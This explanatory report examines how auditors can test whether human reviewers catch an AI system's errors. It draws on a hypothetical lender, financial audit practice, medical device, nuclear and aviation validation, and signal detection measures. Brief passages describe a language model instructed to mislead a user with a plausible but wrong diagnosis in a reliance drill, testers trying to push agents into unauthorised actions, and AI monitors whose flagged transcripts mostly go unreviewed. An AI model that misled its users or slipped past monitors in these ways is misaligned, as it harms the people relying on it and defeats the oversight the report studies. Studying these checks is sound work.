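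The alert gives the example of a company with four branches. Each month, the financial controller of each branch compares its expenses with the previous year's figures and with a forecast, investigates differences above a set threshold, and discusses the results with the chief financial officer. To test this review, the auditor considers whether the forecast is a sound basis for comparison, whether the threshold is low enough to reveal errors that matter, whether the reviewers are competent, and whether they do the review often enough. For selected months, the auditor then obtains the information the controller used, repeats the analysis, and compares the results with the controller's. The auditor also sits in on some of the discussions or reads summaries of them.

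Most of this also applies to the lender, but the branch controller has a forecast to compare with the results, while the loan officer has nothing to compare the AI's recommendation with until they have worked through the file. The lender could change this by asking officers to enter the applicant's income from the payslip before the screen shows the AI's figure, and to explain any difference above 2%. An auditor could then see both figures and what the officer did about the difference.

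Auditors still sometimes accept a review without finding out what the reviewer did. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) reports serious deficiencies in 8 of 64 audits. In three of the eight, KPMG tested a control that relied on a review but did not evaluate the specific procedures the reviewers performed. One of these controls was a review of changes to a computer system before they went live.

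Another of the eight resembles the lender's case. A company had an internal team check the risk ratings of a sample of its commercial loans each year. KPMG tested this control without considering that the team had not finished the reviews in its approved plan.

### SOC 2 reports and the AIUC-1 certificate

The lender's software supplier may also give it a SOC 2 report, as many technology companies do for their customers. In this report, an independent accountant examines controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six months to a year, so it includes the kind of operating test described above.

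Even a Type 2 report on the supplier is unlikely to cover the lender's officers, because the accountant tests the supplier's controls and the officers work for the lender. Some reports list "complementary user entity controls", which are controls the supplier assumes its customers carry out. If the list includes reviewing each recommendation, the supplier's accountant has not tested that review, and the lender still has to show that its officers do it.

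AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for AI agents, meaning systems that can take actions such as issuing a refund. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for such agents. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, accredited outside auditors assess the controls, AIUC runs recurring technical tests, and AIUC then decides whether to issue the certificate. In the company's example of an agent that handles refunds, testers try to make the agent take unauthorised actions and reach restricted data.

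Human review has a much smaller place in the certificate. AIUC describes human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control, which a company can choose whether to select. Flagging risky outputs for human review is also optional, according to myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, an unofficial April 2026 copy of another requirement. The core evidence is a document that defines high-risk outputs and a screenshot of the code or settings that detect them. A company may add a description of its review process, with named reviewers and target response times. An auditor could collect all of this without learning whether any reviewer had ever noticed an error.

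Other certificates have similar limits. In a draft procedure, HITRUST, which runs a certification scheme for information security, suggests confirming that the application lets a person evaluate the AI's outputs and intervene. In the terms used for the lender, this is evidence that the control is present, not that anyone carries it out.

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, announced that companies in its public STAR registry could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. One route into the registry is a SOC 2 examination extended with the alliance's own criteria, so a single entry can show that an accountant has tested the supplier's general controls and that testers have attacked its agent. If the lender's supplier had both the examination and the mark, the lender would know more about the software but still nothing about its own officers.

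Zeltser also objects, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which system to certify. The supplier also chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they would bear the losses if a certified agent failed.

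In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC distinguishes certification from assurance about a particular deployment. It says that a supplier's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has set up and controlled the system properly. It recommends an independent review of the system as the bank uses it, including the arrangements for human oversight.

### Proof drills

In a proof drill, an organisation reconstructs one recent case from its records within a set time. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas in The Regulatory Review, proposes the drill as a test of whether an organisation's records would be useful to an examiner. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where organisations run exercises because a written plan does not show that they are ready for an incident.

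The auditor might choose an applicant whom the lender refused in March. The lender would have to produce the application as the AI received it, the recommendation, the officer's changes and the final decision, each with its time. It would also have to show which version of the AI was running, its instructions and settings, and who had approved any important changes. The file should trace the key inputs to their source, so that an independent reviewer could follow the AI's income figure back to the payslip. It should also name the person responsible for the review and record the checks that took place, any changes the lender made afterwards and the reasons for them.

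For some kinds of work, Bouzoukas suggests starting with a 72-hour limit for producing the file, adjusted for risk. Missing the limit is a sign of a weak control, which the organisation should fix and retest, but it does not prove wrongdoing.

A drill resembles a walkthrough in reverse, because the auditor starts with the decision and works back to the application. The drill makes re-performance much more useful, because without a record of the version and settings in force in March, the auditor could not know what the officer saw on the screen.

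But one case is weak evidence about thousands of others. If the lender could not reconstruct 10% of its files, it would still pass a single drill 90% of the time and twelve monthly drills in a row 28% of the time. These figures assume the auditor picks the cases at random. A lender that chose its own case could prepare one excellent file and reuse it every year.

### How often financial audits fall short

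These methods have a mixed record in financial audit. Each year PCAOB inspectors re-examine parts of selected audits and publish the share with serious deficiencies, meaning the auditor had not obtained enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest figures for the six largest American firms, released in August 2026. The PCAOB has published an overall rate for all the firms it inspected up to 2024.

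| Audits inspected | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | not given |

Audits of brokerage firms had worse results. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Internationally, however, the number of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022, according to a survey described in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

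These figures don't show how often audits in general fall short, because inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky. At KPMG they picked 48 of the 64 audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four. All eight deficient audits came from the risk-based group. By the zero-deviation formula, finding no serious deficiency in the 12 random audits is still compatible with a rate as high as 22% across all of KPMG's audits.

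A deficient audit may also have reached the right conclusion. The inspectors did not classify any of KPMG's eight opinions as incorrect. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) mentions one company that restated its accounts for reasons unrelated to the inspection. PwC then revised its opinion on the company's controls to include a material weakness. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) presents the profession's view that the firms have made meaningful progress and that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

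The fall to 8% is in dispute. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation explains the Big Four's improvement since 2024. The earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. The post suggests that inspection has become more lenient, noting that the Securities and Exchange Commission has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent.

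The post concedes that any answer is speculative, because the inspection process is confidential. Like the lender's low override rate, a low deficiency rate is ambiguous, because it could result from good audits or from inspectors who missed deficiencies or dropped findings.

### Audit as a ritual

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued that it is very hard to observe whether an audit works, since a careful audit and a careless one can produce the same clean report. Auditors also find it easier to examine an organisation's systems of control than the quality of its work. Organisations respond by building systems that auditors can check. These systems may have little connection to the daily work, or they may take it over, so that staff spend their time producing evidence for auditors. In either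 case, the audit reassures people but gives them little information about the work.

The lender's officers could easily open each document for a second and write "income too low" on every file, and an auditor who tested a sample of 59 files would still find no exceptions.

One reply is that financial auditing has ways of correcting itself. The PCAOB warned auditors not to rely on signatures, and its inspectors still fault firms that accept a review without checking how it was done. It also publishes failure rates of 30% or more, which would be odd if auditing were only a ritual. Inspections sometimes lead to corrections too. After inspectors examined one PwC audit in 2024, the audited company restated its accounts.

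Power's supporters could answer that inspection is another layer of the same activity. The PCAOB acknowledges that its inspectors usually have only the auditor's records and the company's public disclosures, with no direct access to the company's books or managers. The inspectors are therefore reviewing records of the auditor's tests of the company's controls.

Some audit procedures become rituals more easily than others. Power's criticism applies strongly to signatures, policies and screenshots. It applies less to re-performance, in which the auditor reaches an independent answer that may contradict the officer's. For the lender, a few dozen re-performed files would therefore be stronger evidence than several hundred signatures, although the sample would still contain too few AI errors to establish how often officers catch them.

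## Methods from safety regulation: testing people and equipment together

Re-performing a loan officer's reviews reveals mistakes after they have happened. In industries where a mistake can kill, regulators want evidence before the equipment goes into use. A device can work on a laboratory bench and still be dangerous if nurses misread its display, so its intended users have to test it under realistic conditions. Regulators of medical devices, nuclear control rooms and aircraft have each developed methods for such tests, and an auditor of human review can borrow from all of them.

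### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends human factors validation, a test for use errors at the end of development. A use error is something a user does or fails to do, contrary to the manufacturer's expectations, that could cause harm and does not result solely from a fault in the device.

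The manufacturer first lists users' tasks and identifies the critical ones, which could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. Severity matters more than likelihood because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and many errors are discovered only when people try the device. At the lender, comparing the AI's income figure with the payslip would be a critical task.

The test needs at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Nurses and patients who treat themselves at home would be separate groups, because they differ in knowledge and may do different tasks. The manufacturer's own employees should not take part, except in the rare cases where they are the only users. The lender might treat new recruits and experienced officers as separate groups. If it had only six officers, it could test them all, but the results might not apply to later hires.

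Participants usually work in a simulated setting, with dim lighting, several alarms or interruptions if real users face them. They get the same training as real users, then wait an hour or even several days before the test, because people forget what they have learned. The instructions are available, but nobody tells participants to read them. Testers may not ask participants to think aloud, since people don't normally do so at work. An officer who had to explain each step would probably check the payslip more carefully than usual.

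Observers record use errors and close calls, in which a participant makes a mistake but recovers before it causes harm. They then interview each participant about every error and difficulty. A participant may have made several errors without noticing, or made none but found a display confusing.

There is no numerical pass mark. The manufacturer traces each error to its root cause and considers whether a design change could prevent it. If serious errors persist, the manufacturer has to show that reducing them further is impractical and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If it proposes more training or a clearer manual, it needs data showing that the change works. By this standard, a lender that responded to missed errors by sending its officers a reminder would have to test whether the reminder helped.

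The manufacturer runs the test itself, and FDA staff judge the report. FDA encourages manufacturers to submit the test plan beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a favourable method after seeing the results.

The minimum of 15 comes from a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people used a piece of software. Groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and even the worst group found 90%. Groups of five found 86% on average, but the worst found only 55%.

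These figures apply to finding problems, not to measuring how often they occur. If none of 15 participants makes a particular mistake, the formula for a sample with no lapses gives a 95% confidence bound under which up to 18% of users could still make it. The lender could use a test of this size to find out why officers miss errors, but it would be too small to support a precise claim about how many they miss.

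The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the changes mainly concern definitions and documentation, and the process is largely the same.

### When the device contains AI

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider the risk that users will misunderstand the information they receive. A doctor may not know that the AI performs worse on one subtype of a disease, or may not be able to tell when it has stopped working properly. The manufacturer's risk assessment should cover how users interpret results and explain which parts of the screen or labelling address each risk.

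According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the draft also recommends how and when the performance of the person and the device as a team should affect the design of a study. In radiology, researchers often use a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same images with and without the AI's help. The researchers then compare both sets of answers with the best available diagnosis. The lender could do the same with old applications. Each officer would decide some files with the AI's recommendation and some without, then swap the two sets a few weeks later. If officers wrongly declined more applicants when they could see the recommendation, the lender would know that the AI was making their decisions worse.

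Manufacturers do not have to send FDA data from a new human factors test for every product. Under a guidance that took effect in August 2026, some need to provide only a short summary, others an explanation of why test data are unnecessary, and others a full report. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions*, notes that the final version lets manufacturers consider how long people have used a similar interface, how complex it is, and how well existing controls work. She still advises companies to be ready to share their test results, because reviewers are likely to ask for them.

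FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) records one of the agency's examples from a public meeting, which concerns software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer changes the algorithm's ability to detect lesions but leaves the screen, users and labelling unchanged, a brief justification and summary are enough.

This saves work, but the doctor's task may have changed even if the screen looks the same. Suppose the old version raised thirty false alarms for every real lesion and the new one raises three. Doctors who used to examine each alarm sceptically may begin to accept them, and the old test would not reveal this change. FDA stresses that its categories determine only what a manufacturer submits, not what testing the manufacturer should do.

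### Nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews how well the design of a nuclear plant suits the people who run it. Reviewers follow the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), which covers planning and analysis, design, verification and validation, and later operation. Verification checks that the control room has the displays and controls operators need and that these follow good design practice. Validation then tests whether a crew can run the plant safely with them.

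The last stage of validation is integrated system validation. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) developed a method and review criteria for it in *Integrated System Validation*. The participants are complete crews with the usual mix of roles, such as a shift supervisor, reactor operators and a technical adviser. Their experience should be typical of the plant's staff. People who helped design the control room should not take part, and the company should not pick its best crews.

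The crews work in a full-scope simulator, which *Human Factors Integrated System Validation in the Nuclear Power Plant Main Control Room* describes as identical to the panels in the main control room. The simulator's readings also have to change as they would in the plant. Otherwise, an operator might have twenty minutes to respond in the simulator but only five in the plant. An inspection procedure directs NRC staff to check how closely the simulator resembles the real room, including the positions of instruments, controls and labels.

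The scenarios cover routine work, equipment failures and accidents, including some in which displays fail or several problems occur together. The testers set the criteria for success beforehand, such as keeping the reactor's temperature within a limit and starting a pump within the time the safety analysis assumes. Other measures, such as workload and how well operators understand the state of the plant, help explain failures. If a crew fails a pass-or-fail measure, the company must resolve the problem before it can treat the design as validated. The company runs the test, and NRC staff review its methods and results.

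Criteria can come from a technical requirement, the performance of an existing control room, or expert judgement. The lender could use the same sources. A technical requirement might be that an officer corrects a wrong recommendation before the refusal letter goes out at midnight. A criterion based on existing performance might be that officers wrongly decline no more applicants than before the lender bought the AI.

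This approach suits a control that depends on several people. A supervisor who catches an operator's mistake helps the crew pass. At the lender, the test would include the manager who rechecks some files and the software that blocks unsigned letters, because an applicant benefits whichever of them stops the error.

A test at the end of a project can come too late to change much. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory therefore describe how to apply verification and validation throughout the design of a control room. The lender could likewise ask a few officers to try the approval screen before signing the contract.

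### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers have to assess what would happen if each important system failed. Their assessment may rely partly on the pilots noticing and dealing with the problem. Regulators' guidance allows designers to make certain assumptions about how pilots respond, which makes the pilot a stated risk control, much like the loan officer.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they were mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could counter the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released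 the switches if the sensor still gave a high reading.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, false sensor readings led the flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites analyses that attribute the crashes to inadequate review of a change to the software and a lack of pilot training. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so many pilots did not know it existed.

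The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's assumptions in a September 2019 report. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the column and use the switches to correct it. If the movement continued, they were to follow a memorised procedure and cut power to the stabiliser's motor. On this basis, Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating affected how much protection the design needed. Regulators expect that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, yet one faulty sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

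Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but its testers made the stabiliser move without simulating the sensor fault that could cause this. In flight, a faulty sensor could also make the control column shake to warn of a stall and trigger alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews of the two flights had to diagnose several problems at once, not just the stabiliser movement that Boeing had tested.

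The NTSB found that none of the crews had responded as Boeing assumed. One of them had flown the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. That crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, eventually cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The next day's crew countered MCAS more than twenty times but never cut the power. The Ethiopian crew did cut it, but they could not turn the stabiliser by hand at high speed, and MCAS activated again after the power came back on.

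Boeing also had evidence against its assumption. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012 and found the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that pilots might face at the same time, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It asked the FAA to require the same for other airliners and to inform foreign regulators. The NTSB also asked the FAA to work with human factors experts to develop ways of validating assumptions about pilots, and then write those methods into its rules. Finally, it recommended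 that the FAA develop standards for tools that help pilots see which failure matters most, and require those tools in airliners.

The FAA grounded the aircraft until November 2020. Boeing first had to change MCAS so that it compared readings from two sensors, acted only once each time the angle became too high, and could never overpower a pilot pulling on the column. The FAA also required new procedures and simulator training, which airline pilots of varying experience first tried out for regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew.

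Many of these changes made the aircraft safer by requiring less of the pilot. The lender could similarly have a second program read each payslip and hold the application if the two figures differed.

The most useful lesson for an auditor is to create a test error by reproducing its cause. For the lender, this would mean giving the AI a badly scanned payslip in a test copy of the system and letting the officer deal with everything that follows. Besides producing a wrong income figure, the scan might trigger a fraud alert and a message about a missing page, and an officer who dealt with both might never check the income. Typing the wrong figure into the approval screen would repeat Boeing's mistake by leaving out those other alerts.

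### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator must explain why its own installation is acceptably safe, rather than only follow detailed rules.

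The argument divides a main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The lender's main claim might be its claim of effect, that the catch rate is at least 50% and the false override rate is no more than 1%. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows enough to reveal 90% of wrong recommendations | An auditor re-performs reviews using only what the officer can see | The AI uses records that neither the officer nor the auditor can see |
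| Officers notice 60% of the errors they could see | A test with wrong recommendations in a realistic workload | The test took place in a quiet week |
| Officers override the AI in 95% of the cases where they notice an error | Override records and interviews | Managers criticise officers who override often |
| Officers change no more than 1% of correct recommendations | A second review of overridden files | The second reviewer knows what the first one decided |
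| Nothing important has changed since the tests | Records of software updates, staffing and lending rules | The supplier updates the AI without telling the lender |

The first three claims form a chain. Of the 500 wrong recommendations, the screen would reveal 450, officers would notice 270 of those, and they would correct about 257. That is 51%, just enough to support the main claim. If officers noticed only half of the visible errors at busy times of year, they would correct about 214, or 43%, and the claim would fail. The auditor should therefore check most carefully whether the test reproduced the normal workload.

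Because an organisation writes its own safety case, it may collect only favourable evidence. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An outside auditor can reduce this risk by trying to fill in the last column of the table before reading the lender's version.

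### Whole-system audits of AI

Davis and colleagues looked for similar methods in AI auditing. They screened 4,259 documents, gathered mainly through searches in November 2024, and found 58 about audits that examine how a system's parts work together or how the system fits into its surroundings. One kind of audit they describe would examine how doctors use an AI's recommendations when deciding which patients to treat first, which is close to the lender's case.

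Davis and colleagues compared AI audits with aerospace practice, where independent auditors follow a recognised standard and test the whole system if the risk arises from the whole system. They selected AI audits that examined more than the model, but nearly three-quarters of these relied on internal auditing, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. About two-thirds of the documents proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. They conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

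Only four of the 58 documents assessed oversight, which the review defines as how clearly people's authority to make decisions is established and exercised. One of them examined whether social workers changed their risk scores after seeing an algorithm's. Even some audits presented as covering a whole system measured only the accuracy of its model. The search may have missed work by companies and community groups because it relied on academic databases.

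A more detailed proposal comes from drug development. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, set out a framework for AI agents that help with tasks such as choosing hospitals for a clinical trial. Several of the researchers work for companies with an interest in such systems, including AstraZeneca and NVIDIA. The framework draws on 113 published sources and interviews with 18 specialists.

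Under VITAL, an organisation assesses the risk of a system before taking any controls into account. Human review is one of those controls, so the organisation has to validate it as part of the workflow and cannot use it to argue that the system was low-risk to begin with. The risk score is:

R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient impact)

*A* runs from 1, for a system that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The multipliers increase the score if an action is hard to undo, hard to explain or likely to affect patients. A system that recommends trial sites scores 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9, a moderate risk. One that compares trial designs scores 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4, a very high risk that requires much more evidence.

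Burugupalli and colleagues describe the multipliers as illustrative. When they tried a set with smaller differences, three of their four examples dropped to a lower risk category. The scale gives a middling score to a system that only gives advice, partly because a person makes the decision. But if the lender's officers approved everything unread, its AI would be making the decisions, whatever the policy said. The framework partly addresses this by having assessors consider what a system could do if its controls failed.

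VITAL's account of human review is more useful to an auditor than the score. Like Kasneci and Kasneci, the framework requires reviewers to have enough information, authority and time, but it adds that when the review takes place also matters. Someone who sees only a final list of trial sites can reject an implausible one but may not notice that the AI left out a suitable hospital at an earlier step. Similarly, the lender's officers may not notice that pages are missing if the AI discards unreadable ones before they open the file. VITAL's examples show what evidence an organisation should collect, but they don't measure how many errors real reviewers catch.

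### How far these methods transfer to a loan office

The tests of devices and control rooms use few people because each session is expensive and a serious problem is often obvious after a few attempts. Missed payslips are less obvious, so a small group is less informative. If 15 officers each reviewed 20 wrong recommendations, the lender would have 300 decisions to analyse, but from only 15 people. Two careless officers could lower the catch rate considerably, and a different group might include no careless officers or five.

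A simulator also cannot fully reproduce an ordinary shift. Participants know that they are being watched and that something is likely to go wrong, so they may be more alert than usual. Airport authorities avoid this problem with covert tests, in which testers try to carry prohibited items past screeners on duty. A simulated loan office needs a realistic queue of files, interruptions and error rate more than it needs realistic furniture. If only one in twenty of the AI's recommendations is wrong in normal work but half are wrong in the test, officers will soon learn to distrust the AI.

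Pilots and reactor operators also have tasks that are more fixed than those of many people who review AI outputs. They follow written procedures, and engineers can usually say what state the aircraft or reactor should be in. Even so, Boeing failed to test an important combination of alerts. The lender's rules provide a correct answer for most applications, but someone who reviews an AI's legal advice or medical summaries may face a new kind of error every day. An auditor there can test a sample of known errors but should limit the conclusion to those kinds of error.

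Software that changes after approval creates a further problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer of an approved AI device can make changes that follow an agreed plan without a new supplement to its approval, provided the device remains safe and effective. Updates can also change the controls, as when Tesla strengthened Autopilot's warnings to drivers in a 2023 recall. A lender whose supplier updates the AI every month could not repeat a full test after each update.

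It could instead decide in advance which changes require one. Burugupalli and colleagues suggest revalidating a system after material changes to its data sources, models, instructions, permissions or intended use. For the lender, the list should also include changes that affect only the officers, such as a new approval screen or a doubled workload. After a smaller update, a few officers could review a short set of test files, and a full test would follow if they missed more errors than before. The auditor's report would then name the version of the AI, the screen and the staffing level that the results apply to.

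## Measuring how many AI errors the reviewers catch

The lender's log shows 300 overrides but not how many were right, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Suppose an auditor reviews the 300 files and finds that the officers were right to override 200 recommendations and wrong to override the other 100. The AI made 500 wrong recommendations, so the catch rate is 200/500, or 40%. The false override rate is 100/9,500, or about 1%. The remaining 300 wrong recommendations took effect, and 300 people were denied loans they qualified for under the lender's rules.

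In its rewritten claim, the lender promised a catch rate of at least 50% and no more than 95 false overrides. The officers miss both targets, the second by only five files.

The 3% override rate would not have revealed any of this. If it fell to 2% the following year, or about 200 overrides, the AI could have improved or the officers could have become careless. In the first case, the supplier might have halved the AI's errors to 250 while the officers worked as before. They would then correct about 100 errors and wrongly change about 100 sound recommendations, leaving 150 people without a loan by mistake. In the second case, the officers might correct only 100 of the AI's 500 errors while still wrongly changing 100 sound recommendations, which would leave 400 people without a loan by mistake.

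### Skill and reluctance

A reviewer may miss an error because it looks just like a sound recommendation, or may have doubts and approve it anyway. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to tell these cases apart. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error when they see signs of one.

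Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, use the same theory to study why people detect less as a long task wears on. In the model, each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Wrong outputs tend to give more evidence than correct ones, but the two overlap. The reviewer objects whenever the evidence exceeds a certain level, the criterion. For the lender, a hit is a corrected error and a false alarm is a false override, so an auditor can calculate both quantities from the two rates:

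d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A catch rate of 40% gives −0.25 and a false override rate of 1.05% gives −2.31. The officers' sensitivity, d′, is therefore about 2.05, and their criterion, c, is about 1.28. A d′ of zero would mean they overrode wrong and correct recommendations equally often. A positive c means they are reluctant to override.

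The table compares them with three imaginary teams. The first three rows all have 300 overrides.

| Officers | Errors corrected (of 500) | Correct recommendations changed (of 9,500) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's team | 200 | 100 | 2.05 | 1.28 |
| A team that overrides 3% of files at random | 15 | 285 | 0 | 1.88 |
| A more skilled team | 290 | 10 | 3.28 | 1.44 |
| A team with the lender's skill but less reluctance | 323 | 444 | 2.05 | 0.65 |

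The last team catches many more errors than the lender's team but is no better at recognising them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) discusses tests of how well people work with AI, and warns that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. It recommends also including true but surprising statements, to see whether people wrongly flag them. The lender's auditor could do this with correct recommendations that look odd, such as a decline for an applicant with a high income who already owes more than the rules allow.

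Some reluctance to overrule the AI is sensible, because 19 of every 20 recommendations are correct. How much is sensible depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. If refusing a good applicant does five times as much harm as approving a bad one, officers with a d′ of 2.05 would do least harm with a criterion of about 0.65 (last row). They would wrongly approve 444 applicants, far more than the lender's limit of 95. The limit therefore reflects a judgement about whose losses matter more, which the applicants may not share.

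The distinction also helps the lender decide what to change. Low sensitivity suggests a poor screen or poor training, while a high criterion suggests that officers see problems but expect trouble if they object. The same feature could affect either measure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on language models that check other AI systems' work, considers two opposite effects of a long, careful-looking explanation. It might make errors harder to spot, which lowers d′, or give the checker more to doubt, which lowers c and leads to more rejections of correct work.

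With few cases, the formulas can give unusable results. If an officer catches all five errors in a test, the catch rate is 100% and *z* is infinite. A common correction adds half an error to the number caught and one to the total, giving 5.5/6, or 92%.

### Reviewing a random sample again

The auditor in the example knew there were 500 wrong recommendations. A real auditor has to estimate the number, and the most direct way is to re-perform a random sample of reviews. A second reviewer decides each file without seeing the AI's recommendation or the officer's decision, and a third person settles any disagreements.

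To estimate a catch rate of around 40% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs this many wrong recommendations:

n = 1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1² = 92.2, or 93

Only one file in 20 contains a wrong recommendation, so the auditor would have to review about 1,860 files to find 93. At ten minutes each, that takes 310 hours.

The auditor can get nearly the same precision from 1,000 files instead of 1,860 by treating overridden and accepted files separately. Reviewing all 300 overrides shows how many errors the officers corrected. The auditor then only has to estimate how many errors remain among the 9,700 recommendations that officers accepted. A random sample of 700 of these would contain about 22 errors, which would put the catch rate between roughly 30% and 51%.

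This method uses the AI's real errors and the officers' real working conditions, and nobody has to deceive the officers. Its weak point is the second reviewer, which is why the third person matters. The accepted files include 9,400 correct recommendations, so a second reviewer who wrongly faults just 1% of them would add 94 false errors to the 300 real ones, lowering the measured catch rate from 40% to 34%.

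### Seeded errors, covert tests and reliance drills

The auditor can create 93 errors instead of searching for them. The auditor takes files that clearly qualify for approval under the lender's rules, arranges for the AI to recommend declining them, and puts them in the officers' queues. This test requires 93 files instead of 1,860, and the auditor knows the right answers beforehand.

The measured catch rate depends on which errors the auditor plants. Reviewers will catch an income of minus £3,000 but may miss one that is £300 too low. The best way to choose which errors to plant is to sample the AI's past errors. The auditor should also reproduce the causes of those errors, which Boeing's testers failed to do in their own tests.

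In a covert test, the auditor poses as an ordinary customer. For example, the auditor might apply for a loan under an invented name with a payslip that the AI is known to misread. This tests every step from the application to the decision letter, including the software and any recheck by a manager. It is slower than seeding, and if the AI reads the payslip correctly, the auditor learns nothing about whether the officers catch its errors.

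*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related exercise, the reliance drill, in which an investigator deliberately makes an AI system's advice worse and sees whether the user follows it. The investigator can edit the advice by hand or instruct the AI to mislead. In the paper's demonstration, a language model told to mislead attributed a sound in a patient's chest to the wrong heart defect and offered a plausible reason. It typically gave the right answer without that instruction.

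Their definition of over-reliance is narrower than missing an error, because it covers only people who follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. To show this at the lender, the auditor would also need to give the same files to comparable officers without a recommendation. If these officers approved only 40% of the applicants, the files were difficult, whereas if they approved 90%, the AI's recommendation was misleading the officers who saw it. Where there is no obvious threshold, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting mistakes of varying seriousness so that managers can see what size of mistake gets through.

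The auditor must also decide where in the process to place the errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines human review of AI agents inside the companies that build them, where other AI systems do most of the checking. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. An auditor who tested only those 50 would learn nothing about flaws that never reached a person. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to place flaws throughout the agents' work and report the share that both the monitors and the people miss. They know of external tests of the monitors but no published test of the human reviewers.

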